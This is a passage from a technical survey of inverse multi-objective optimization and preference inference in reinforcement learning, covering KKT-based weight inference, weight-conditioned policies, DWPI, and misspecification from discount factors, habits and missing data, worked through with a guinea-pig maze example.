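Operations researchers have studied a similar inverse problem for decisions made all at once, such as an investment portfolio or a medical treatment plan. In inverse multi-objective optimization, someone chooses a decision $\mathbf{x}$ to minimize a weighted sum of costs $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ subject to constraints $c_j(\mathbf{x}) \le 0$. The analyst observes the decision and infers the weights. When the costs and constraints are smooth and convex, the decision is optimal if

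$$\sum_i w_i \nabla f_i(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_j u_j \nabla c_j(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{0}, \qquad u_j \ge 0, \qquad u_j c_j(\mathbf{x}) = 0.$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Without constraints, the first equation is $J\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{0}$ again. Each multiplier $u_j$ measures how strongly constraint $j$ restricts the decision, and it is zero unless the decision is at that constraint's limit. For an observed decision, the conditions are linear in the unknown weights and multipliers, so they are easy to solve.

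The constraints solve the problem of the animals that never vary. The decision is now the four visit probabilities, which cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The conditions then require every visited location to have the same score and every unvisited one to score no higher. The weights that satisfy these conditions form exactly the weight regions, which the artificial randomness had obscured.

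*Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy* (Chan, Craig and colleagues, 2014) applies inverse optimization to cancer treatment. According to *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018), the method infers weights on several known linear criteria from a single noisy observation, and the inferred weights lead to clinically acceptable treatments. This tests the weights in practice, although two different weightings could both produce an acceptable plan. If no weights make a plan exactly optimal, the analyst can use the least-regret weights instead.

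Dong and Zeng focus more on decisions from many people, who may have different weights as well as make errors. They show that treating all the variation as error can produce the wrong weights. In their example, everyone wants two quantities to be small, but some care more about one and some about the other, so their choices fall into two groups. The average choice lies between the groups, where it is optimal only if both weights are zero. Forcing the fitted decision onto the boundary of the allowed region gives a worse result, because the inferred weights then imply that people want both quantities to be large.

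Their own method gives each person a separate weight vector. It spreads $K$ candidates evenly over the possible weights, computes the best decision for each, and assigns every observed decision to the candidate whose best decision is nearest. It can also estimate unknown parameters of the costs or constraints at the same time. If the costs and constraints are all known, only the assignments are left to estimate.

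One of their test problems has these two costs:

$$f_1 = x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + 6x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad f_2 = 2x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 12x_1 - 10x_2.$$

If someone chooses $(1, 1.33)$, the gradients of the two costs are about $(8, 7.33)$ and $(-8, -7.33)$, so the weights are equal. If a measurement error changes the recorded choice to $(1.3, 1.33)$, the weight on the first cost falls to 0.47, whether the analyst minimizes the gradient or finds the nearest optimal decision.

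Dong and Zeng prove that the inferred weights converge to the true ones as the numbers of people and candidates grow, but only under strong conditions. The costs must be strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, and the data must be free of noise. Different weights must lead to different decisions, which is not true in the maze. If the costs have unknown parameters, the true values must be the only allowed ones that explain all the decisions. The paper gives a second pair of costs with the same set of efficient decisions as $f_1$ and $f_2$. The person who chose $(1, 1.33)$ would have a weight of 0.5 on the first cost in one pair and 0.6 in the other.

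Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*, process decisions one at a time and test how well the method recovers the weights of a whole population. They simulated 1,000 people with uniformly distributed weights, using the same two costs up to a factor of one half, and added noise to every decision. The method also had to learn the linear parts of both costs. The recovered distribution was roughly uniform in the middle but not near the ends, where the limits on the decision lead people with different weights to make the same choice. For example, anyone whose weight on the first cost exceeds 5/6 chooses $(0, 0)$, so the data can't be used to tell a weight of 0.85 from one of 0.99.

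A second test simulated 1,000 investors who balanced return against risk across eight stocks, with weights on return clustered around 0.5. The analyst did not know the expected returns of five of the stocks. With 41 candidate weights, the error in the estimates of those returns was 0.009, compared with 0.127 for 11 candidates, and the recovered weights roughly followed the true bell curve. Few investors had extreme weights, which probably made the task easier.

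## Inference models trained on simulated agents

Many of the methods so far compute an agent's behaviour from scratch for each candidate set of weights. A weight-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, avoids this repetition by taking the weights as an input. An analyst can search for the weights that make the policy behave like the demonstrator, or use the policy to generate behaviour with known weights and train a second network to predict the weights from the behaviour.

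### One policy for every weighting

Training differs from ordinary reinforcement learning mainly in the first step:

1. At the start of an episode, draw a weight vector at random.
2. Let the agent act with these weights as part of its input, and record the reward vectors.
3. Multiply each reward vector by the weights to get a score.
4. Adjust the network so that it scores higher under these weights, then start a new episode with new weights.

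Similar weights usually call for similar behaviour, so training with one weight vector helps with its neighbours. The network can also get worse at weights it has not trained on recently. To prevent this, Abels, Roijers and colleagues, in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), train on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights from an earlier episode. In their test task, Minecart, an agent digs up two kinds of ore, sells them and pays for fuel. In one of the seven regions of its weight space, fuel is so important that the best policy is to collect nothing, so an observer who sees the cart stay at its base learns little about how the agent values the two ores.

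*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* shares solutions between weights more directly. Its network estimates a value vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, and the training target is

$$\mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}').$$

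The update maximises over weight vectors as well as actions. Suppose the network learns about location 3 of the guinea-pig maze while training on a hay weight of 0.5. When it next trains on 0.45, an ordinary update would use only the behaviour learned for 0.45. This update also uses the behaviour learned for 0.5, and so selects location 3 as the better option. The network thus approximates the sets of vectors that convex hull value iteration stores exactly.

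The approximation gets worse as the number of optimal policies grows. In a test with 64 optimal policies, this update scored 0.987 and an ordinary update scored 0.914 on a measure of how many the network had learned, where 1 is perfect. Both scored lower with 128 policies. An analyst who relies on the network cannot recognise a demonstrator who follows a policy it has never learned.

Researchers now use weight-conditioned policies on much larger problems. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) trains one to control a humanoid robot, whose style of movement changes with the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a language model that takes its preference weights from the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

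However, a policy may ignore the weights it receives. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual metrics can miss this. Expected utility, for example, takes all the returns the agent has produced, picks the best one for each weight vector, and averages the scores. Suppose a simulated guinea pig ignores its weights and goes to locations 1, 2 and 3 equally often. It produces all three useful returns, so its expected utility is 0.76, the same as a perfect agent's, but its actual average score is 0.53.

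One proposed remedy is to measure the rank correlation between each objective's weight and how much of that objective the agent obtains. An analyst should run a check of this kind before inferring weights from behaviour, because weights that do not affect behaviour cannot be recovered from it.

### Searching for the weights that score best

To infer hidden weights from scores alone, *A Generalized Algorithm* keeps the trained policy fixed. It draws weight vectors from a normal distribution restricted to valid weights, tries each one as the policy's input, and moves the distribution's mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ towards the inputs that score well:

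$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\mu}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim N(\boldsymbol{\mu})}\big[\text{score obtained by } \pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, \mathbf{w})\big].$$

This finds an input that works well, but that input may not be close to the hidden weights. If the hidden hay weight is 0.9, every input above 0.6 sends the agent to location 1 and scores 0.9, so the search can't distinguish between these inputs. An analyst who can see the reward vectors as well as the scores doesn't need the search. For example, a run to location 1 has a reward vector of (1, 0), so its score is the hay weight. In general, exact scores for $d$ runs with linearly independent reward vectors give $d$ linear equations, which determine all the weights.

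*A Generalized Algorithm* tests the search on a tree whose 64 leaves hold fruits with different amounts of six nutrients. In each test, all the preference weight was on one nutrient. After 15 episodes, the estimated weight on that nutrient was 0.96 for protein and 0.75 for vitamins and for minerals.

Results were less clear on five variants of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, each of which rewarded a single objective. After 100 episodes, the correct objective had the largest estimated weight in three variants. The largest weight was on staying alive in the variant that rewarded only time, and on coins in the one that rewarded only defeating enemies. The true weights in all these tests were entirely on one objective, so the results are little evidence of how well the search would recover a balanced preference.

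### Searching for the weights that fit the actions

*Promptable Behaviors* needs no scores. It records what a person does in each state and looks for the weights under which the trained policy would most probably have done the same:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{w}).$$

The search adjusts only the weights, of which there are at most five, and averages the results from several starting points. It uses the likelihood from the Bayesian section, except that a neural network supplies the action probabilities. The randomness left in the policy after training takes the place of a separate rationality parameter. If people make more mistakes than the trained agent, the estimate is distorted in the same way as when an analyst assumes too high a $\beta$.

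The search works only if the policy is somewhat random. If the policy always takes the best action, the probability of a visit to location 3 is 1 for hay weights between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 outside that range. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the search stays where it started.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that looks for an object in a house. The robot has five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and moving safely. Raising the weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.9 increased the safety reward and reduced exploration, which shows that the policy responds to its weights.

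People then gave demonstrations for five scenarios, such as searching at midnight without waking a child. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the recovered weights with weights that experts had assigned to each scenario. They also asked people to choose between trajectories generated for two different scenarios, and counted how often they chose the one meant for the scenario in question. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

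| Human input | Amount | Cosine similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| Comparisons between two trajectories | 50 | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| Comparisons between groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| Comparisons between groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| Written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 1 | 0.61 | 60.0% |

Assigning equal weights to all five objectives can match the similarity of 0.71 obtained from one demonstration. Several of the experts' sample answers in the paper put 0.6 on the main objective and 0.1 on each of the other four. Equal weights have a cosine similarity of 0.707 with such an answer, which is exactly the figure for human demonstrations. The similarity rises to 0.77 for sample answers that split the priority between two objectives. If the experts' weights for the test scenarios resembled these sample answers, the estimates from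 demonstrations were no closer to the experts' weights than equal weights would have been.

Demonstrations also gave the most even weights of any input. The researchers suggest this is because many similar weight vectors can produce the same trajectory. Comparing groups of trajectories worked much better, but it requires asking people questions instead of observing what they do.

### Training a network to predict the weights

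Dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI) avoids searching when a new demonstrator arrives. Lu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and revised it in their 2024 paper. The method treats inference as a regression problem, with behaviour as the input and weights as the output:

1. Train a weight-conditioned agent in the environment.
2. Go through a grid of weight vectors. For each one, let the agent act and record its total on each objective, making some of the demonstrations deliberately suboptimal.
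3. Train an ordinary neural network $f$ to predict the weights from the totals, by minimizing the squared error
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|\mathbf{w}_i - f(\mathbf{V}_i)\big\|^2.$$
4. For a new demonstrator, average the totals over its demonstrations and pass the result through the network once.

The 2023 inference network was small, with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and it produced an estimate in less than a second. The first two steps take most of the work. On the simplest task, the agent was a separate table of action values for each weight vector, with the weights spaced 0.01 apart. That spacing gives 101 weight vectors for two objectives but would give about 4.6 million for five. On the larger tasks, a single network took the weights as an input.

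The training data includes suboptimal demonstrations so that the inference network learns to account for mistakes. Lu and colleagues first produced them by inserting one or two unnecessary steps, which added time but left the other totals unchanged. Three quarters of the training data had these extra steps. The 2024 version uses a more general method called truncated soft Q sampling, in which the agent ranks actions by value, keeps the best $N$, and chooses among these at random, with better actions more likely. This method generates half of the demonstrations, and the rest are optimal.

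The paper prints the probability of choosing an action as proportional to $e^{-\beta Q(s,a)}$. With a positive $\beta$, the minus sign would make the worst of the retained actions the most likely. It would also break the truncation, because the procedure sets the values of the discarded actions to minus infinity, and $e^{-\beta Q}$ would then be infinite for them. Lu and colleagues describe their aim as simulating a demonstrator who sometimes takes the second- or third-best action, so the formula should read

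$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)} \quad \text{for the } N \text{ best actions, and } 0 \text{ for the rest.}$$

For example, Louis likes hay and carrot equally, so his two best options are location 3, which scores 0.6, and location 4, which scores 0.55. If $N$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 10, he goes to location 3 on 62% of the suboptimal runs and to location 4 on the other 38%.

### Squared error and the average weight

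Many weight vectors lead to the same behaviour, so the training data contain identical totals with different labels. The network can give only one answer for each input. If the labels for one input are $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and the network answers $c$, the squared error is lowest when

$$\frac{d}{dc}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(w_i - c)^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i.$$

A well-trained network therefore returns the average of all the training weights that produced the observed behaviour. In the maze, with optimal demonstrations and hay weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives these answers:

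| Observed behaviour | Training weights that produce it | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to location 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Goes to location 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Goes to location 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent trained on a hay weight of 0.95 goes to location 1, so the network estimates its weight as 0.8. More training would not improve the estimate, because an agent with a weight of 0.65 behaves identically.

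The 2023 results on Deep Sea Treasure, a task with ten treasures, show this pattern. DWPI estimated a weight of 0.75 for the last treasure, whose weights range from 0.51 to 1, and 0.42 for the treasure before it, whose weights range from 0.34 to 0.50. Both estimates are almost exactly at the middle of their ranges.

The average is a sensible answer for many purposes. It is the posterior mean of Bayesian inference, with the distribution of training weights as the prior and the simulated mistakes as the noise model. Like the centroid of a weight region, it leads to the policy with the lowest expected regret. A Bayesian analyst has to state the prior and noise model, whereas in DWPI they are implicit in the choice of training data. The distribution of training weights deserves particular attention. For example, *Which Preferences to Train On?* picks weights adversarially while training its model,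 and reusing those weights as labels would bias the averages towards the most frequent ones.

An average can also be a value that none of the possible demonstrators has. One example is a network trained on single runs, with $N = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, and applied to the animal that insists on 0.7 hay and always goes to location 4. No optimal demonstration ends there. In the suboptimal ones, location 4 is among the two best options when the hay weight is between 0.46 and 0.57, and again when it is above 0.67. The average over both ranges is 0.66, which lies in neither, and the network's output does not indicate the problem.

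A network that outputs a distribution over preference weights could show the range of plausible values. *Learning What Matters Now* trains a network that maintains a probabilistic belief about changing weights, using recent reward vectors as evidence. However, the agent uses this belief to choose its own actions. The reported gains measure its performance after the objectives shift, not how accurately it could infer another agent's weights.

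### The correctness argument

Lu and colleagues offer a proof that a neural network is suitable for this task. They use the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set to within any chosen error. They apply the theorem to the function that maps total rewards to weights, and conclude that a suitable network exists.

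The argument depends on such a function existing, but none exists for optimal demonstrations, because the totals (1, 0) correspond to every hay weight from 0.6 to 1. Lu and colleagues recognise elsewhere in the paper that a range of weights can be equally correct. Choosing a representative weight for each range, such as its average, repairs the argument. The maze has only three optimal totals, and a continuous function can easily pass through the three resulting points.

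The repaired argument proves much less than "correctness" suggests. The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but not that training will find it or that the chosen function gives the right answer for a demonstrator whose totals fall between the three points.

### Results in three environments

Lu and colleagues compared DWPI with the projection method and MWAL, two methods that repeatedly train an agent on candidate weights and compare its total rewards with the demonstrator's. They used Deep Sea Treasure, the Traffic task and Item Gathering, in which the agent collects items of three colours alongside a second agent that prefers the red ones. The Item Gathering task's six objectives include the second agent's success, which can have a negative weight if the demonstrator is competitive.

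Half of the demonstrations in every test were suboptimal. The 2024 results were:

| | Deep Sea Treasure | Traffic | Item Gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objectives | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Measure | Estimates in the correct region | Squared difference in totals | Squared difference in totals |
| DWPI against projection | 100% correct, 20% higher | 94.91% lower error | 75.24% lower error |
| DWPI against MWAL | 100% correct, 42% higher | 98.12% lower error | 75% lower error |
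| Time saved against projection | 94.83% | 88.41% | 81.67% |
| Time saved against MWAL | 88.35% | 68.02% | 49.85% |

The times for DWPI include training both the agent and the inference network. The savings were smaller in the 2023 experiments, where all the methods had similar time budgets, and ranged from about 16% on Traffic to 77% on Deep Sea Treasure. The advantage should grow with more demonstrators, because DWPI reuses its trained network while the other two methods start again for each demonstrator.

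The comparison with projection is more informative than the one with MWAL, because Lu and colleagues' version of MWAL uses unscaled updates. They attribute MWAL's poor results to random environments and suboptimal demonstrations, but in 2023 it also failed on Traffic with optimal demonstrations.

On Deep Sea Treasure, an analyst could look up the agent's treasure in a table and read off the range of weights without a neural network, because the ten optimal policies and their weight regions are known. DWPI is more useful when there are too many policies to list or when chance affects the totals, as in the other two tasks.

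### What counts as a correct estimate

Lu and colleagues avoid scoring an estimate by its distance from the true weights, because two nearly equal weight vectors can lie on opposite sides of a region boundary and lead to different behaviour. For an agent in the maze with a hay weight of 0.61, an estimate of 0.59 is off by only 0.02 but predicts location 3 instead of location 1. An estimate of 1 predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, even though it is off by 0.39.

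When the optimal policies are known, both papers therefore count an estimate as correct if it falls in the same region as the true weights. The 2023 paper applied this test once to each of the ten treasures, while the 2024 paper applied it to every weight vector on the grid, which gives large regions more influence. Always answering 0.75 would be correct for only one treasure in ten but for about half of the grid.

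When the optimal policies are unknown, the 2024 paper runs the weight-conditioned agent twice, once with the true weights and once with the estimate, and takes the squared difference in total rewards:

$$\big\|\mathbf{V}^{\pi(\hat{\mathbf{w}})} - \mathbf{V}^{\pi(\mathbf{w})}\big\|^2.$$

This measure works well if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's results, but objectives with larger numerical values dominate it. Taking five extra steps adds 25 to the error, while missing an item adds 1. The measure also relies on the agent responding properly to its weights. If the agent ignored them, every estimate would lead to the same behaviour, and the average error would be zero apart from random variation.

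The 2023 paper reports the estimated weights, so their accuracy can be checked more directly. With optimal demonstrations on Traffic, no weight was off by more than 0.05 in any of the four driving styles. DWPI also recovered the competitive agent's weights in Item Gathering almost exactly, although the simulated agent received a separate flag indicating whether the weight on the second agent's success was negative. In the 2024 version, the network infers negative weights without the flag.

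DWPI did worse on the other three agents in Item Gathering. The cooperative agent's true weight on red items was 0.30, but DWPI estimated it as 0.07. Its estimates for the cooperative, fair and generous agents were almost identical, with no weight differing by more than 0.03. If these agents happen to collect similar totals, a measure based on returns would barely reflect the error, even though it is serious for someone who wants to know whether an agent cares about red items.

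Lu and colleagues also trained the network on how often the demonstrator visited each position, instead of on total rewards. Total rewards worked better on Deep Sea Treasure, visit frequencies worked better on Traffic, and the two were about equal on Item Gathering. Visit frequencies can let the network distinguish behaviours that yield the same totals, such as an animal always going to location 4 and another getting the same average meal elsewhere.

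### Demonstrators that differ from the training agents

In all of these tests, the demonstrator was the same kind of agent that had produced the training data. It made the same kinds of mistakes, and Lu and colleagues kept the suboptimal share at 50% for every weight vector. On Deep Sea Treasure, the test weights also came from the training grid. The results show that the network can recover weights from behaviour generated by its own simulator, even when the simulator is noisy. They provide much less evidence that it can do so for people or for agents trained by someone else.

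The match matters because an agent's mistakes depend on its weights. Suppose again that $N$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 10, and that the network learns from averages over many runs. An agent with a hay weight of 0.95 goes to location 4 on 6.6% of its suboptimal runs, or 3.3% of all its runs if half are suboptimal. Suppose a new animal has the same weight but chooses in the noisy way every time. It goes to location 4 on 6.6% of all runs, which in the training data is typical of an agent with a hay weight of 0.84, so the network would underestimate how much the animal likes hay.

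An animal that makes no mistakes causes the opposite error. Even the training agents with a hay weight of 1 go to location 4 on 2.4% of runs, so if an animal never goes there, the network would probably estimate its hay weight as close to 1, even if the true value were 0.65.

Averaging 100 demonstrations also makes the task easier than it would usually be with a person. If a driving style leads to a collision on 20% of runs, 100 runs measure that rate with a standard error of four percentage points, whereas a single run shows only whether a collision occurred. An analyst with only a few human demonstrations should at least train the network on averages over the same number, so that it learns how unreliable such averages are.

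Both DWPI papers leave human demonstrations to future work. The test in *Promptable Behaviors* did use people, who are unfamiliar demonstrators in this sense. Its estimates from single demonstrations were much less accurate than DWPI's results on simulated agents, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to using people. A useful next test would be to train the inference network on one kind of agent and apply it to others whose weights are known, such as agents that plan only a few steps ahead or agents trained by a different algorithm.

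Until such tests exist, an analyst can check each estimate without further training by giving the inferred weights to the weight-conditioned agent and comparing its totals with the demonstrator's. For the animal at location 4, the network estimates a weight of 0.66. With that weight, the simulated agent goes to location 1 and gets (1, 0) instead of the animal's (0.7, 0.4).

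## Systematic error, non-linear trade-offs and missing objectives

Most noise models assume that mistakes are random. Suppose Louis, who likes hay and carrot equally and has a $\beta$ of 10, gets distracted on 20% of his runs. If he picks a location at random on those runs, a maximum-entropy fit still gives a hay weight of 0.50, but $\beta$ falls to 8. If he instead goes to location 1 out of habit, the fitted hay weight rises to 0.59 and $\beta$ falls to 4.9. More runs would make the analyst more confident in the 0.59 without correcting it.

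The habit is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between how the demonstrator acts and how the inference method assumes it acts. The mismatch can come from the model of mistakes, the assumption that trade-offs are linear, or the list of objectives.

### Errors in people and in trained agents

People have habits and biases, and they plan only so far ahead. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that data from people differ detectably from data generated by the standard models of noisy or optimal choice. They doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of such mismatches, except perhaps in narrow domains.

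Trained agents err for other reasons. An agent whose training ends early may have learned to collect a common reward but not a rare one, so its behaviour suggests a lower weight on the rare one. Exploration noise can also bias behaviour in one direction. An agent that takes random steps near an enemy gets attacked more often, which looks like a low weight on avoiding attacks.

Errors in a neural network's value estimates can make a linear preference look non-linear. Suppose an agent has a hay weight of 0.55, but its network estimates the value of location 3 as 0.55 instead of 0.6. Location 1 also scores 0.55 and location 4 scores 0.565, so the agent always goes to location 4. No agent with linear weights and correct values would do this.

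An analyst can often investigate a trained agent's errors by switching off exploration, inspecting the value estimates, or training similar agents on known weights and measuring how far off the inferred weights are. Much less of this is possible with people, although they can follow assigned goals in an experiment.

### A wrong discount factor

The discount factor can be hard to determine whether the demonstrator is an artificial agent or a person. Developers choose it for their agents but may not publish it, and estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

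Suppose one unit of hay is next to the cage and one unit of carrot is five steps further away. With a hay weight of $h$, the animal goes to the hay if

$$h > \gamma^5 (1-h), \qquad \text{or} \qquad h > \frac{\gamma^5}{1+\gamma^5}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the boundary is at 0.37, so an animal with a hay weight of 0.45 goes to the hay. An analyst who assumes a $\gamma$ of 0.99 puts the boundary at 0.49 and wrongly infers that the animal's hay weight is above that. At a distance of 20 steps, the boundaries are 0.11 and 0.45, so the possible error is much larger.

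Limited foresight has a similar effect. An animal that looks only three steps ahead doesn't consider the carrot and goes to the hay unless its hay weight is zero.

### Which mismatches the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate ask when an analyst with unlimited data but the wrong model of behaviour would still learn an acceptable reward. Their weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

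| Assumed model | Mismatches tolerated under the weaker standard | Mismatches tolerated under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any demonstrator that takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight only |

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either standard.

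In the theorem, the learned reward can have any scale, so a wrong $\beta$ only rescales it. When the weights must sum to 1, they can't be rescaled, so a wrong $\beta$ changes their ratio instead. This is why a misjudged $\beta$ moved the hay weight from 0.9 to 0.62 in the earlier example.

The Boltzmann model's broad tolerance under the weaker standard also depends on flexible rewards, because the theorem requires that the model can reproduce the observed policy exactly. It can do this for any set of visit rates above zero when each location has its own free reward. But with only hay and carrot weights, the model has two numbers to fit all four visit rates and can't reproduce Louis's habit.

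### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the worst-case distance is at least 0.5.

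Their explanation uses three states. An agent can go from $s_0$ to $s_2$ directly or by way of $s_1$. Take any reward, add $\gamma_1 x$ for entering $s_1$, and subtract $x$ for leaving it. The value of the detour then changes by

$$\gamma_1 x - \gamma x = (\gamma_1 - \gamma)x.$$

For an agent with discount factor $\gamma_1$, nothing changes, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether $x$ is 0 or a million. For any other discount factor, a large enough $x$ reverses the choice.

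They also consider small errors in the observed policy. In any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, such as the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders. For example, an agent that barely prefers hay and one that barely prefers carrot both choose almost at random. Requiring every reward to have the same overall size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from terms like $x$ that have no effect on behaviour.

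These are worst-case results, and a single pair of badly confused rewards is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may remove such pairs. A short list of known objectives is a strong restriction, because the analyst can't add an arbitrary $x$ to the reward. In the example with the carrot five steps away, changing $\gamma$ from 0.90 to 0.91 moves the boundary only from 0.371 to 0.384.

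But a listed objective can also behave like $x$. Suppose an animal can enter a tunnel that gives it 0.9 units of hay and 0.01 units of carrot now but takes away 1 unit of hay at the next step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the hay gain and the discounted hay loss cancel out, so every animal that likes carrot at all enters the tunnel, including one with a hay weight of 0.8. An analyst who assumes a $\gamma$ of 0.91 calculates a net loss of 0.01 units of hay and concludes that the animal's hay weight is at most 0.5. When an action brings immediate gains and later losses, an analyst should repeat the inference with a range of discount factors.

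### Limiting the size of the error

Knowing the size of the error can help even if the analyst doesn't know its direction. The regret allowances of Kim and colleagues keep every reward under which the demonstrator's shortfall is small enough, and they work for habits as well as random mistakes. Louis's habit and his ordinary noise together cause a shortfall of about 0.055 per run. An allowance of 0.06 gives hay weights from 0.48 to 0.64, a range that includes his true weight of 0.5. The range is wide, but finding it requires only a large enough allowance, not a model of his mistakes.

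### When the record is incomplete

Missing data can make a correct demonstrator look wrong. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, B appears better under standard methods, and the doctors appear to be wrong 25% of the time.

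The same problem can bias weights. Suppose an animal with a hay weight of 0.3 normally goes to the carrot at location 2, but on a quarter of days that location is empty and the animal goes to location 3. If the experimenter doesn't record the empty days, the visits to location 2 imply a hay weight of at most 0.4 and the visits to location 3 imply at least 0.4. Only 0.4 satisfies both, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong.

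Benac and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are experts and ask how much missing information would make their actions look optimal. They give each trajectory $n$ its own adjustment $\mathbf{z}_n$ to a shared reward and solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_n \|\mathbf{z}_n\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{total mismatch with the recorded actions} \le \zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the mismatch that the analyst will accept. In practice, the algorithm works in two phases:

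1. Fit one reward to all the trajectories with a version of maximum causal entropy, setting every $\mathbf{z}_n$ to zero.
2. Freeze that reward. Then let each trajectory raise or lower the reward of particular actions near chosen points in the state space, with a penalty on the total size of these changes.

Because the reward is frozen, the adjustments explain only what the recorded data can't. The method also adds each adjustment to the reward without an adjustable multiplier, since increasing the multiplier could make $\mathbf{z}_n$ arbitrarily small.

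In tests that included navigation tasks and a cancer-treatment simulator, the size of the adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of missing information, and missing features that didn't matter had little effect. The method doesn't recover the missing information. It also can't tell a missing blood-pressure reading from a doctor's mistake, because it assumes mistakes are rare.

### Thresholds and strict priorities

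The fourth animal insists on 0.7 hay and then takes as much carrot as it can. This can happen without any missing data, because the animal doesn't trade hay for carrot at a fixed rate.

A strict priority can be harder to notice than a threshold. An animal that always puts hay first, and considers carrot only to break ties, ranks the four locations 1, 4, 3, 2. Any hay weight above 2/3 gives the same ranking, so a linear model fits it perfectly. But when the animal is offered (0.7, 0) or (0.69, 1), it takes the first dish, a choice that would require a hay weight above 0.99 in a linear model.

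Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer priorities of this kind, which they call lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. They cite evidence that people often reason like this and give medical examples such as organ transplantation, where doctors consider both how well the organ matches and how urgently the patient needs it.

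Their model compares two options $x$ and $y$ on one objective at a time. On objective $i$, the probability that $x$ is significantly better is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i)}}.$$

The threshold $\varepsilon_i$ is the smallest difference that usually matters, and $\alpha_i$ plays the role of $\beta$. If neither option is significantly better, which the model writes as $x \equiv_i y$, the decision passes to the next objective. With $k$ objectives in order of priority, the probability of preferring $x$ is

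$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y).$$

For example, suppose an animal puts hay first with a threshold of 0.2, uses no threshold for carrot, and has an $\alpha$ of 20 for both. Location 4 has 0.1 more hay than location 3, a difference the animal treats as negligible 88% of the time. When it does, it usually chooses location 3, which has more carrot. Overall, it prefers location 3 to location 4 about 86% of the time.

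Thresholds can even make preferences circular. With a hay threshold of 0.35 and no noise, the animal prefers location 1 to location 3 because the difference in hay, 0.4, exceeds the threshold. It prefers location 3 to location 4, and location 4 to location 1, based on carrot, because those differences in hay are below the threshold. No single score, linear or otherwise, can represent this cycle. Hüyük and colleagues' model can, because they don't require the observed preferences to be consistent.

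The method learns the reward functions, their order, the thresholds and the noise together, by gradient descent on the likelihood. If the objectives are already known, there is much less to learn, although five objectives can still have 120 orders. Explaining the fourth animal's choices, however, requires a reward that isn't on the list. A threshold on raw hay would have to be above 0.3 for the animal to choose location 4 over location 1, but below 0.1 for it to choose location 4 over location 3. A learned reward that is 1 for at least 0.7 hay and 0 otherwise solves the problem.

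The data are pairwise comparisons of options rather than demonstrations. In the maze, each visit can count as a preference for that location over the other three. In a longer task, the analyst would have to work out which alternatives the demonstrator was considering.

### Testing a linear fit

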